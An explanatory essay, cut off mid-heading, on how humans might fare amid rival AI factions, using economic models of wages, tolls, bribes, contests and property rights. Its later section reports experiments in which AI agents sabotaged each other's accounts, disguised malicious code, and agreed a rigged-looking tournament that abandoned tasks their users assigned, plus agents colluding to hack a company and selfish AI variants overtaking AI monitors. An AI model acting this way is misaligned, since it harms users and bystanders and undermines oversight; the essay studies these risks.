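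Suppose it takes 5 units of computing to replace a worker for a month, and each unit is worth 4, so the wage is 20. If there are 200 workers and 1,000 units of computing, people earn 4,000 out of a total output of 8,000. If computing then grows to a million units and each unit keeps its value, people still earn 4,000, but total output is now 4,004,000. Their share has fallen from half to about a tenth of one percent. Supplementary jobs don't prevent this decline, because they pay less than it would cost to replace the worker; otherwise, employers would replace the worker.

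Workers can receive a small share of income without being poor. Restrepo proves that if labor and computing are the only scarce resources, total wages never fall below their level before AI, though some workers may earn less. A group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers have to pay them at least what they could earn there.

Restrepo's argument and Mohseni's result seem to conflict because they start from different disagreement points. Restrepo assumes that people who refuse an offer can return to their old lives, while in Mohseni's argument the AI may have taken what those lives required or outbid them for it. A zone without AI needs land, and Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if the zone must compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI could expand the supply of energy and usable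 land, and partly because the total of wages and land rents would still rise. A rise in that total is reassuring for people who own land, but the tenants in the earlier example own none and were harmed by higher rents.

Full automation may also be a long way off. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats human work as a large set of small tasks, some much harder for machines than others. In its model, wages can rise forever if enough hard tasks always remain, but they collapse if machines can eventually do every task.

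In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, people remain necessary but still lose badly for a time. AI automates many jobs at once, leaving a long tail of harder tasks. So many workers crowd into those tasks that wages collapse, and they recover only after enough new capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again. Korinek and Suh also find that a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals can slow growth and worsen the outlook for wages. Slower automation could benefit workers considerably, but it would sacrifice a growing fraction of output, which two factions racing each other would have little reason to accept.

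### Preferences for human work and cheap humans

People might want other people to do certain jobs even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation became possible.

In most economic models of automation, people own the machines and can spend the profits on human workers in nostalgic jobs, such as priests. If the factions instead own most of the economy and don't care whether a human conducts a wedding, only other humans will pay the priest. Nostalgic jobs could then spread income among people but bring in little from the factions.

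Growth might help more, by reducing the share of resources people need. If they could get 100 times as much out of each unit of resources as before AI, they would need only 1% of resources instead of 25%, and bidding could maintain their standard of living until θ reached 0.99. But at θ = 1, an indifferent AI has no reason to leave them even that 1%. Yudkowsky imagines AIs that surround the Sun with solar collectors. If they left a gap for Earth's sunlight, they would lose about one part in two billion of their energy, equivalent to $77 for someone with $170 billion. The small size of that loss wouldn't by itself give them a reason to accept it.

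An AI that cares about people does have a reason. Mohseni represents this care by α, the weight an AI gives to human welfare, with the remaining weight going to its own goal. For a fully independent AI, people can stay above their baseline only if

α > κx_h / (κx_h + b)

where b, the value of the pre-AI baseline, is about 0.63 in this example. If people need a quarter of resources, an AI with a capability of 1 must have an α above 0.28. If its capability is 100, α must be above 0.975, because it gives up 100 times as much output by leaving people their quarter. The exact numbers depend on how one measures the two payoffs, but the requirement keeps rising with capability.

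The level of care an AI must have for people stops rising if people's needs shrink as fast as AI capability grows. If the AI with a capability of 100 had to leave people only a quarter of 1%, the required level would return to 0.28. The level also stops rising if the AI's goal is satiable, meaning that extra resources eventually add little to it. Mohseni assumes that goals are insatiable and acknowledges that this could be false. Some care is still necessary if people also want to be able to correct the AI, since even an AI with a limited goal may resist correction.

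Yudkowsky doubts that developers will build easily satisfied systems, because persistence makes AI more useful. In one security test, OpenAI's o1 model found that its target had failed to start, so it started the target itself and obtained the answer. The test shows persistence within a task, but it provides little evidence about whether AI goals will be insatiable, because a system can pursue a limited goal just as persistently.

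### Would independent AIs leave people alone?

People could also keep what they have because nobody bothers to take it. In a comment on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as humans lose power, harming them becomes easier but less worthwhile. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never stand in the way of anyone's plans today. Barnett expects humans could still secure something like a comfortable retirement.

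This works well against a faction that wants to remove an opponent, but less well against one that wants the land people live on. Barnett considers the second case by comparing humans to the wild animals people kill when they clear forests, and gives reasons to expect better treatment. Unlike animals, humans can negotiate, make agreements and perhaps enhance their own abilities. AIs might also adopt norms that protect weaker agents, since each AI could one day be weaker than its successors.

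The last reason suggests a benefit from rivalry that doesn't depend on human labor. Two factions unsure which will be stronger in ten years might both welcome a rule that protects the weaker one. But they could write the rule to protect only AI factions, or ally against humans, as Steven Byrnes warns in a reply to Barnett.

Rivalry could also weaken whatever care the AIs have for people. In another part of Mohseni's analysis, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so a variant that leaves people a quarter of its resources grows more slowly than one that leaves them nothing. To stop the selfish variant from spreading, monitors must take at least a quarter of its resources on average. If they catch it half the time, they must take at least half of its resources each time they catch it. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, they catch fewer offenders as selfish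 variants spread among them, and past a certain point the selfish variants take over.

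## When people must deal with every rival at once

The customers and suppliers in the earlier examples could deal with one faction and ignore the other, which is why competition helped them. People who need something from both factions can't get better terms from one by threatening to switch to the other. They may even pay less if the factions form a cartel.

Economists call two sellers substitutes if a buyer needs only one of them, as with two ferries across the same stretch of river. The sellers are complements if the buyer needs both, as with a ferry and the only road leading away from its landing.

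### Two toll gates on one road

Suppose a road crosses the territory, and 100 − P people travel it each month when the total toll is P. Running the road costs nothing. If one faction owns the whole road, it earns P(100 − P), which is largest at a toll of 50. Fifty people then travel, and their surplus is ½ × 50 × 50 = 1,250.

Now suppose that faction A owns the western half and faction B the eastern half. Each sets its own toll, and every traveler must cross both halves. If B charges b, A earns a(100 − a − b) by charging a, and it earns the most when

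a = (100 − b)/2

B's best toll follows the same rule, so each ends up charging 33.3. Each traveler then pays 66.7 in total, only 33.3 travelers make the trip, and their surplus drops to 556. The factions' joint revenue also falls, from 2,500 to 2,222.

They end up there because neither counts the loss its toll causes the other. Suppose each starts by charging 25, for a total of 50, which is what a single owner would charge. If A raises its toll to 37.5, 12.5 travelers stay home, but the rest pay A more, and its revenue rises from 1,250 to 1,406. B's revenue falls from 1,250 to 938. A gains 156, but B loses 312. A single owner would bear that loss too, so it wouldn't raise the toll.

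With n keepers on the road, each charges 100/(n + 1), and the total toll is

P = 100n/(n + 1)

| Independent keepers | Toll at each gate | Total toll | Travelers | Travelers' surplus | Keepers' joint revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 556 | 2,222 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 200 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 900 |

With nine keepers, each toll looks modest, but together they drive away 90% of the people who would use a free road. Merchants faced many such gates on the Rhine, once Western Europe's main trade route. *Tolling the Rhine in 1254* (Gardner, Gaston and Masson, 2002) counts 79 places that collected tolls on the river and its tributaries at some time between 800 and 1800, though not necessarily all at once.

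Cournot published the general result in 1838 in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, using metals instead of roads. One monopolist sells copper, another sells zinc, and both metals are useful only for making brass. Brass then costs more than if one owner sold both metals, and the gap widens as the number of necessary ingredients grows. An earlier chapter covers substitutes, using the owners of identical springs, and Cournot called the contrast between the two cases "essential and very remarkable". With the demand in the road example, n spring owners would bring the price down to 100/(n + 1). Two of them would charge 33.3, half the combined toll of two toll keepers.

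Breaking up a monopoly can therefore lower or raise what people pay. Suppose one faction owns two parallel roads. If it splits into two factions with one road each, they undercut each other and the toll falls toward zero. If each faction instead gets half the length of both roads, travelers must pay both, and the total toll rises from 50 to 66.7. Competition authorities recognize that a merger can likewise lower prices. *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot* quotes merger guidelines that call a merged firm's incentive to lower its margins on complementary goods "the Cournot effect".

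### Keeping tolls low

In a cartel of toll keepers, a member cheats by raising its price. The factions could agree to charge 25 each, but either could then gain 156 a month by raising its toll to 37.5. If cheating would permanently return both factions to their separate tolls, each needs a patience of at least 0.53 to keep the agreement, close to the 0.5 that two sellers of medicine need to keep prices high. Travelers would want the toll agreement to last, unlike patients, who would want the medicine agreement to collapse.

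The order in which the factions act also matters. Suppose A announces its toll first and can't change it. It charges 50, because it knows that B will respond with only 25. A earns 1,250, more than the 1,111 it gets when they choose at the same time, so it has a reason to act first. But travelers now pay a total of 75, and B earns just 625. *Price Setting on a Network* (2019) finds that, more generally, when some sellers in a chain can influence the prices that others set, both total profit and welfare fall further.

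Bargaining could remove the problem. *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining* (Spulber, 2016) studies sellers of complementary inputs who offer supply schedules to manufacturers and then negotiate with each one. Output is the same as it would be with a single seller of all the inputs, and the total price of the inputs is lower. A shipping company that could negotiate with both factions might therefore do better than the road example suggests, though a family facing a posted toll at a gate has less chance to bargain.

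### Permits and bribes

Officials who take bribes can be complements too. A baker may need approval from the fire inspector, the health office, the tax office and the town planner, and can't open the shop if any of them refuses. If each sells approval separately, the road table applies with bribes in place of tolls, so the baker pays the four offices a total of 80. A corrupt mayor who controlled all four would charge 50, and more bakeries would open. If instead any one office could grant full approval, the officials would undercut one another and the bribe would fall toward zero.

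Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why some governments are much more corrupt than others. They argue that corruption is very high under weak governments that don't control their own agencies. A strong government can also be corrupt, but it has a reason to stop one office's bribes from reducing what another collects.

In *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, Olken and Barron (2009) tested the theory on truck drivers in Aceh, Indonesia. Soldiers and police ran checkpoints where drivers handed over cash or a packet or two of cigarettes. The payments had little to do with enforcing the law, since officers mentioned a specific violation in fewer than 0.5% of them. A driver who refused risked a beating, a long delay or a ticket that would make him miss days of work.

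Local surveyors rode along on 304 trips between November 2005 and July 2006 and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments, including bribes at weigh stations. Truckers usually travel with an assistant, so the officers apparently didn't notice anything unusual. The surveyors' records were more reliable than interviews, because drivers interviewed after their trips reported more than twice as much in bribes as the surveyors saw. Illegal payments averaged about $40 a trip, or 13% of its cost, which was more than the driver and assistant earned. The trucks came from companies willing to cooperate, so they may not represent all the traffic.

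A peace agreement had just ended a 30-year civil war, and the government was withdrawing more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh. On the road from Meulaboh, on Aceh's west coast, to Medan, the number of checkpoints inside Aceh fell from about 31 to 2.5 per trip. The last part of the road is in North Sumatra, another province, where no troops left and trucks still went through about 12 checkpoints. Olken and Barron could therefore see how officers in North Sumatra reacted when most of the checkpoints in Aceh disappeared.

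They raised their prices. The table translates the estimates into what would happen if the number of checkpoints on a trip fell by half.

| How officers set bribes | Each remaining bribe | Total paid at checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| By custom, whatever others charge | No change | Falls 50% |
| One boss sets them all | Doubles | No change |
| Each officer decides alone | Rises, but less than doubles | Falls by less than 50% |
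| Lowest estimate from Aceh | Rises 46% | Falls 27% |
| Highest estimate from Aceh | Rises 73% | Falls 14% |

These results rule out bribes fixed by custom, but most of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out bribes set by a boss. A second test compared districts within each trip, since troops left different districts at different times. If district commanders had set the bribes, crossing a district would have cost the same however many checkpoints it had. In the main estimates, a district with half as many checkpoints cost about a third less to cross, which is consistent with officers setting their own prices. This comparison also makes it less likely that a general trend, such as recovery from the 2004 tsunami, caused the price changes.

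The bribes moved in the direction the theory predicts but were much smaller than in the road example. According to Olken and Barron, drivers on the two main routes met an average of 90 checkpoints before the withdrawal and 18 afterwards. Under the road formula, the total toll would have fallen by about 4%, from 98.9 to 94.7. They estimate that payments at checkpoints fell by 51%, so officers were evidently not charging as much as drivers would pay.

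Officers may have held back because greed risked a political backlash that would close every checkpoint. The study offers some support for this. About two weeks after a press conference on its early results, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell by more than a quarter, around the time of a police crackdown. AI factions would have less reason to hold back if no government could close their gates.

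A crackdown can also make bribery more expensive for the people who pay. In a pilot survey on the road between Jakarta and Bandung, on Java, Olken and Barron found that truckers mostly made monthly payments to police officials and criminal organizations, and paid little at checkpoints. The officials may have centralized their bribes to avoid charging too much in total. Removing the people at the top could then raise the cost of a trip, if the officers on the road stayed and began setting their own prices.

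### The last gate

When tolls are posted, travelers at least know what the whole trip will cost. Suppose instead that each faction names its price when a traveler arrives. Someone who values the trip at 80 pays 33.3 at A's gate and drives on to B's. The traveler can't recover the first toll, so B can demand almost 80. A traveler who expects this stays home, and neither faction earns anything.

Economists call this a hold-up problem, and Feinberg and Kamien (2001), in *Highway robbery*, analyze it using two owners of successive stretches of road. *Hold-up and Repeated Interaction* finds that trade may collapse if buyers deal with a chain of such sellers only once, but that repeated dealings ease the problem. The first and last sellers then take all the profit, and those between them break even. A merger that leaves out the last seller doesn't lower the price. People who hoped for a cartel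 of several AI factions would therefore need the last faction they deal with to join it.

Olken and Barron compared bribes at the same checkpoints in Aceh for trucks going in each direction, since a checkpoint near Medan came late in the trip for trucks arriving in the city and early for those leaving it. They found that bribes on the Meulaboh road rose by about 16% from the start of a trip to the end. They found no clear pattern on the other main route, which passes through several cities, perhaps because officers there couldn't tell how far a truck was going. Bribes were also about 17% higher when an officer had a visible gun, so prices depended partly on what would happen to a driver who refused.

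### What people need from both factions

Whether people between AI factions should welcome a cartel depends on what they need.

| What people need | Who must cooperate | Likely effect of a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Safe passage through both factions' land | Both | One toll, lower than two separate tolls combined |
| Freedom from attack | Both | One demand for payment instead of two |
| Power from A's plants over B's lines | Both | A lower total price for electricity |
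| Clean air | Both | One price for cutting pollution, if people can pay for it |
| Medical advice | Either | Higher fees and no independent second opinion |
| Food and other goods | Either | Higher prices |
| Jobs | Either | Lower wages |

Freedom from attack is a complement because A's promise not to bomb a village is worth little if B may bomb it. A shopkeeper inside one gang's territory pays only that gang, but people within reach of both factions may face two demands. Clean air is a less extreme case, since the air improves somewhat even if only one faction cuts its smoke.

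A cartel that charges less than two separate factions would together may still leave people badly off. On a free road, travelers' surplus would be 5,000, four times what they get when they pay a single toll of 50. If the road was free before the factions arrived, both arrangements leave travelers worse off than they were before AI.

The factions can also change which needs are complements. A job at A's factory requires only A's cooperation until B puts a checkpoint on the road to it. If B then charges workers 10 a month to pass, a wage of 30 is worth only 20 to them, and B may raise its toll if A offers more. People can sometimes remove such dependencies. For example, a village that relies on A's power plants and B's power lines can do without both if it gets enough solar panels.

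Most people would need things of both kinds. Suppose the road's users also buy the factions' medicine. A cartel covering both gives them 694 more in surplus as travelers. As patients, they lose 2,400 if the factions would otherwise have undercut each other on price, but only 622 if the factions would have competed less fiercely, by choosing quantities. Overall, the cartel could therefore leave them much worse off or slightly better off. They would do best if the factions agreed on tolls and competed on medicine, but factions that meet to discuss tolls can also discuss the price of medicine.

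## Humans as bystanders to AI rivalry

A bystander is someone whom no faction needs to pay but who is harmed by the factions' rivalry. A family downwind of faction A's factories breathes the smoke even if it never buys A's medicine or works for A. If A and B fight over a dam upstream, the family may lose its water too. Customers can withhold their money and suppliers their labor, but this family has nothing that either faction wants. A third faction therefore wouldn't make the family a better offer, and it might add to the pollution.

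### Why bystanders can't buy relief

Suppose A's smoke costs a village of 1,000 people 30 a month in illness, and a filter would cost A 10. If a court enforced the villagers' right to clean air, A would install the filter, because that is cheaper than paying them 30 in compensation. If A had a legal right to pollute instead, the villagers could pay it 20 to use the filter, which would leave both sides 10 better off.

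Each of these bargains needs an enforcer. Without one, A owes the villagers nothing for the smoke, and if they pay for a filter, A can keep the money and leave the filter off. They could pay only after inspecting the chimney each month, but then A could earn more by threatening to burn dirtier fuel. B might also learn that making smoke is a way to get paid.

The villagers also have to raise the money. Each would owe only 0.02 a month, but everyone breathes the same air whether they pay or not, so each has a reason to let the others pay. *The political economy of organized crime* (Skaperdas, 2001) describes a similar problem for residents and shopkeepers who want to protect themselves without a mafia. A small group who know one another can organize patrols, but free riding gets worse as the group grows. Skaperdas considers the mafia the main obstacle, since neighbors who can deter a thief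 won't fight a heavily armed gang.

### Fighting for a prize

Economists use contest models to study rivals who spend effort to win a prize and can't recover that effort if they lose. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) starts from a version in which each rival's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort. The same formula can also give each rival's chance of winning the whole prize.

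Suppose the dam is worth 100 to whichever faction controls it. If A spends x on fighting and B spends y, A can expect to gain

100x/(x + y) − x

If B spends 25, A does best by also spending 25. It then has an even chance of winning the dam, worth 50, and is left with 25 after subtracting its effort. Spending 30 would leave it with 24.5, and spending 20 would leave it with 24.4. B faces the same choice, so both spend 25. With n equal factions, total effort is

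E = 100(n − 1)/n

Suppose also that each unit of effort costs bystanders half a unit, for example because stray drones hit houses and power lines.

| Factions | Effort by each | Total effort | Left for the factions | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, after a merger | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 45 |

As the number of factions grows, each fights less, but the total amount of fighting increases. This hurts bystanders because the factions compete by doing damage, whereas customers gain when sellers compete harder to make better offers.

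Skaperdas reaches a similar conclusion about gangs. They usually win territory by arming themselves rather than by charging residents less for protection, so more competition diverts more people and money from production to fighting. The harm to ordinary business may be even larger than the resources spent on fighting. Firms in gang territory invest less and avoid assets that are easy to destroy, which could leave fewer jobs even for people who never meet a gang member.

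If bystanders had a right to compensation, the two factions would have to pay for the harm they caused, and each unit of effort would cost them 1.5 instead of 1. Their total effort would fall from 50 to 33.3, and bystanders would receive full payment for the remaining harm of 16.7.

### When rivals fight harder

The harm also depends on how much a small advantage improves a faction's chance of winning. In the dam example, a faction that puts in slightly more effort than its rival becomes only slightly more likely to win. If the faction that put in more effort always won, each would have to be unpredictable, because a rival that could predict its effort could put in slightly more and take the dam. In equilibrium, each would pick an amount at random between 0 and 100. Their total effort would average 100, so the average harm to bystanders would double from 25 to 50.

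Some of these fights cost more than the dam is worth. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries show in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that rivals of this kind don't together spend more than the prize is worth on average, but two rivals will do so half of the time, and a very large number will do so 44% of the time.

Overconfidence can also increase the fighting. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) studies contestants who overestimate how much their effort will affect the result. Slight overconfidence makes them fight harder, while extreme overconfidence makes them fight less, because they think a small effort is enough. In either case, overconfidence attracts more contestants.

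A bigger prize doesn't always lead to proportionally more fighting. If the value each faction places on its share grows with the square root of the share's size, a prize 100 times as large attracts only ten times the effort. Dickson and colleagues use this kind of diminishing value to explain why lobbyists often spend surprisingly little to win very valuable favors, while participants in laboratory contests often spend more than a small prize is worth. A faction whose goal is nearly satisfied might therefore fight only moderately over a continent. If its goal were open-ended, the harm to bystanders could keep growing with the prize.

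### Deterrence, destruction and failed deals

The basic contest happens once, and all effort in it does damage. Real factions might build weapons they never use, and each might hold back because it expects the other to retaliate.

Suppose the contest repeats every month, and A and B agree to spend only 4 each. Each then gains 46 a month instead of 25, and the harm to bystanders falls from 25 to 4. If A cheats, its best choice is to spend 16, which gives it an 80% chance of winning and an expected gain of 64. If the factions return to full fighting from then on, cheating isn't worthwhile as long as each faction values a gain next month at least about 46% as much as the same gain this month.

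Complete disarmament would spare bystanders the remaining harm, but it is harder to sustain. If neither side had any forces, a cheater could win the whole prize with almost no effort, so the factions would need a patience of at least 0.67 to keep the agreement. Bystanders may therefore be safer with two lightly armed factions than with two that have promised to disarm but are tempted to cheat.

The contest model also assumes that fighting doesn't damage the prize. If everyone knew that war would destroy 30% of the dam's value, the factions would be fighting for only 70. Their total effort would fall to 35 and the direct harm to 17.5. But people downstream could lose much more than they gained from the reduced fighting if they depended on the part of the dam that the war destroyed, as Native trappers depended on the beaver that competing fur companies helped to deplete.

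The factions could avoid all of these costs by dividing the dam's output peacefully. If talks failed, they might fight a limited war and then negotiate again. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could rule out a second attempt.

It also argues that AI systems are more likely to have incompatible bargaining habits if different developers train them separately. It compares this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Average offers among Western university students usually range from 42% to 48%, but across 15 small-scale societies they range from 25% to 57%. People in one place might therefore refuse an offer that seems normal in another. The evidence for AI systems is only an analogy, but it suggests that before any factions exist, developers could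 train their systems to bargain in compatible ways, or build one joint system that has no rival to fight.

A joint system matches the top row of the contest table, where harm to bystanders is zero. But that figure covers only harm from fighting. The system would still run factories, and their smoke could be just as bad.

### The case for monopoly over harmful goods

When production itself harms bystanders, a monopoly can help them by producing less. The economist James Buchanan applied this idea to crime in *Defense of Organized Crime* (1972), arguing that a monopoly's tendency to restrict output, usually an objection to it, is an advantage when the public wants less of the product. A syndicate that monopolizes illegal gambling charges more and sells less than competing gangs would. The conference paper was published as "A Defense of Organized Crime?" in Rottenberg's *The Economics of Crime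 and Punishment* (1973).

In the medicine market from the customer example, people buy 100 − P doses at a price of P, and each dose costs 20 to make. Suppose making each dose also pollutes a river, which costs people downstream 15.

| How the factions behave | Doses sold | Buyers' surplus | Harm downstream | Buyers' surplus minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 40 | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| Choose quantities separately | 53.3 | 1,422 | 800 | 622 |
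| Undercut on price | 80 | 3,200 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

Patients want the cartel to collapse, but people downstream want it to last because competition between the factions would pollute their water more. If the same people buy the medicine and drink the water, they do best when the factions undercut each other, because they gain more as patients than they lose from the pollution.

If we count patients and people downstream together, the cartel is better for them than price competition only in extreme cases, when each dose does more than 60 of harm. At exactly 60, either arrangement leaves them 1,600 worse off than if nobody made the medicine. In this market, a cartel is never their best option, because competition is better for them when the harm is small and a ban is better when it is large.

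Buchanan's conclusion is easier to defend if the buyers' gains count for little, as they might to someone who thinks gambling ruins gamblers. It also makes more sense if a ban is impossible to enforce, because the cartel may then be the only thing limiting production.

Charging the competing factions for the harm would work better than either a cartel or a ban, but it requires the enforcer that bystanders lack. If the factions had to pay people downstream 15 for each dose, the price would be 35 and patients would buy 65 doses. Patients' surplus would be about 2,113, and people downstream would be fully compensated for the 975 of harm.

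Buchanan also saw an advantage for the police in criminal monopoly. Each increase in law enforcement spending eventually reduces crime by less than the one before, and officers can watch a few large criminal groups more cheaply than many small ones. This helps only if the police remain independent of the groups they watch. *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly* (Sisk, 1982) reconsiders the argument for criminal monopoly by treating the police as suppliers of something criminals need, such as a promise not to enforce the law.

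Suppose the medicine cartel can get inspectors to ignore a dirtier method that costs 10 a dose instead of 20 but does 30 of harm per dose instead of 15. It then makes 45 doses and causes 1,350 of harm, more than the 1,200 that two clean factions would cause while undercutting each other.

### Harm that a cartel has no reason to prevent

Members of a cartel have a reason to stop harming each other, and outsiders may benefit by accident. Suppose smoke from member A's factory costs member B 10 a month by damaging its machines and costs a nearby village 20. A filter costs 8 a month. A won't buy one on its own, but A and B together gain 2 a month from it, and the village gets clean air for free.

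Suppose A could instead move its chimney for 5 a month, which would send the smoke away from B and toward the village. The factions would save 3, and the village would get even more smoke. When the factions make an agreement, they take account of the harm to the village only if the village can make them pay for it.

The American Mafia also limited violence among its members for practical reasons. According to *The Industrial Organization of the Mafia*, which uses declassified FBI reports, violent disputes consumed resources, destroyed things and attracted police attention. The resulting investigations harmed other members as well as the one who started the dispute, so each member had too much reason to use violence. The organization responded with a hierarchy and its own system of courts. Outsiders could benefit from this restraint, but it depended partly on the police being able to hurt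 the whole organization. AI factions that no longer feared human police would not have that reason to limit violence.

A cartel may also have more means to expand. In *Crime and Economics*, a paper excerpt published in The Harvard Crimson, the economist Thomas Schelling asks how much organized crime depends on having at least one major market that can support a dominant monopoly. Profits from such a market can help a syndicate enter others.

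The medicine cartel makes a profit of 1,600 a month, while factions that undercut each other make nothing. Suppose the cartel spends a quarter of its profit on new factories, and every 100 it spends permanently adds 10 to the monthly harm downstream. That harm starts at 600 and rises by 40 each month, so after 15 months it reaches the 1,200 that price competition would have caused, and then exceeds it. People downstream are better off under the cartel in its first year, but they would be wrong to expect the benefit to last.

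### Three agents on one server

A small experiment with real AI systems included both a fight and a settlement that left outsiders' interests aside. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model control of separate virtual machines (simulated computers). A fourth machine held a working Python program. The researchers told one agent to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. The researchers watched each group for up to four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

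Agents on every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were impeding them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One agent on Mythos Preview reasoned that locking out the others might harm real colleagues, but that an endless fight would make the server unusable. A business that depended on that server would have been a bystander to the fight.

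Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, some by passivity, when all but one gave up, and some by truce, when all three agreed. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in about 118 of 120 episodes (98%). Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models ended by force or didn't settle, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

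The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. Anthropic's count of truces includes episodes in which an agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic also warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster and don't necessarily coordinate better. Still, a short fight that ends in repairs is better for anyone who needs the server than a long one.

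Some truces served the users well, with the agents apologizing, removing their malicious code, explaining the conflict and asking a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the conflict themselves by holding a tournament to see which language made the program run best. In one, the Rust agent proposed the contest expecting Rust to win, and reminded itself not to look as if it was choosing measures that favored Rust. The other two agents accepted defeat and gave up the tasks their users had assigned.

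*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) concludes that the truce succeeded while two of the three users lost what they had asked for. Those users would also have lost if the Rust agent had won by force, since the agents had incompatible instructions for the same program. But the truce denied the two users the chance to decide for themselves. They might have preferred another language for reasons a speed test couldn't measure, or chosen to keep three separate versions.

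According to the same commentary, the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents full control of the system, so the results don't show how often such fights happen in ordinary use. Anthropic based the experiment on behavior it had seen in a real deployment, but it tested only its own models. The agents' conflicting goals came from their instructions, so they could resolve the dispute by calling in a human. Two factions with goals of their own might have no human who could settle their dispute.

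Agents can also harm bystanders without any hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, checking for an opening 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117. As in the contest over the dam, each agent tried to increase its share of something fixed, and most of the combined effort was wasted. Anyone else who needed the system would have had to wait behind them.

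Agents that cooperate can also harm outsiders. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers revealed that their agents had worked together to hack another company, as Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Anderson argues that developers face a difficult tradeoff when they train agents to work in groups. Rewarding cooperation may make agents too willing to abandon their own task for the group's, while training them to compete may encourage them to threaten rivals or, as in the pricing experiments, form cartels. Training agents to resist exploitation by others could also make them harder for people to correct.

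## Property rights that a market needs and AI systems may ignore

All of the market results so far depend on the premise that nobody can take what people hold without their consent. Economists seldom mention this premise because it is roughly true in the markets they study. However, Richter and Rubinstein (2024) note in *No Prices No Games!* that the standard model of exchange assumes perfect enforcement of property rights.

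Suppose a power plant's electricity is worth 100 a month to each faction. If the operators' ownership is secure, bidding pushes the price up to 100. But if either faction could seize the plant at a cost of 15 a month, neither would pay more than 15, and adding bidders who could seize it at the same cost wouldn't raise the price.

Enforcement raises the cost of a seizure. If the police catch half of all thieves and make each one pay 170, a seizure costs an average of 15 + ½ × 170 = 100, and the operators can get the full price again. If a faction is so strong that the police can collect only 20 from it, a seizure costs it an average of only 25, so it will pay the operators no more than 25.

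### What enforcement includes

| Part | What it does | Usual supplier | How a faction could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Shows who owns what | A land registry | Ignore or alter the records |
| Contract law | Makes promises binding | Legislatures and courts | Take the payment and break the promise |
| A court | Settles disputes | Judges | Reject the ruling |
| A superior force | Carries out the ruling | Police and, in the end, an army | Become stronger than the force |

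The first three parts depend heavily on the fourth. A shopkeeper cheated by a supplier rarely has to call the police, but only because the supplier knows what would happen if it ignored a court. Taxpayers cover most of the cost of all this, so that cost doesn't appear in a simple model of a market.

An enforcer can also take sides. The Southern courts that punished planters for hiring each other's workers were enforcing contracts, and they helped keep workers' pay down. People between two AI factions would need an enforcer stronger than both factions and willing to use its strength on people's behalf.

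### Three houses in a jungle

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, examine what happens when nobody enforces property rights. They rank everyone by strength and let anyone take what a weaker person holds without losing anything in the process. A "jungle equilibrium" is a distribution of goods in which nobody wants anything they could take.

Suppose faction A owns a hill house, faction B owns a marsh house and a human family owns a river house, and each can use only one house. All three like the marsh house least. Both factions prefer the river house to the hill house, while the family prefers the hill house.

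In a market, A and the family swap, because each owns the house the other wants most. B also wants to move, but nobody wants its marsh house, so it stays.

In the jungle, A is the strongest, B comes next and the family is the weakest. Richter and Rubinstein describe one way such a society could settle down. Everyone starts without a house and goes to the best one they can take. A and B both go to the river house, and A wins it. Meanwhile, the family moves into the hill house. B then evicts the family, which goes to the marsh.

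| | Starts with | Gets in the market | Gets in the jungle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction A | Hill house | River house | River house |
| Faction B | Marsh house | Marsh house | Hill house |
| Family | River house | Hill house | Marsh house |

Nobody has to fight, since everyone knows who would win. The result is also efficient, meaning no other arrangement would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Giving the hill house back to the family, for example, would leave B with a house it likes less.

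Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this holds more generally. In effect, the strongest agent chooses first, the second strongest chooses from what is left, and so on. Any other arrangement would give some agents different houses. The strongest of those agents already has its favorite of the houses that stronger agents left, so it would be worse off.

Economists often praise markets because they lead to efficient outcomes. Rubinstein aims partly to show that someone could praise the jungle in the same terms, since initial strength determines who gets what there, as initial wealth does in a market. Rubinstein doesn't recommend the jungle, but the comparison is a useful warning that two factions could reach a peaceful and efficient settlement that still leaves people with the worst share.

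Rubinstein cites the long history of slavery as evidence that labor isn't safe from this either, even if a faction needs a worker's cooperation to use the worker's skills.

### When the weakest get nothing

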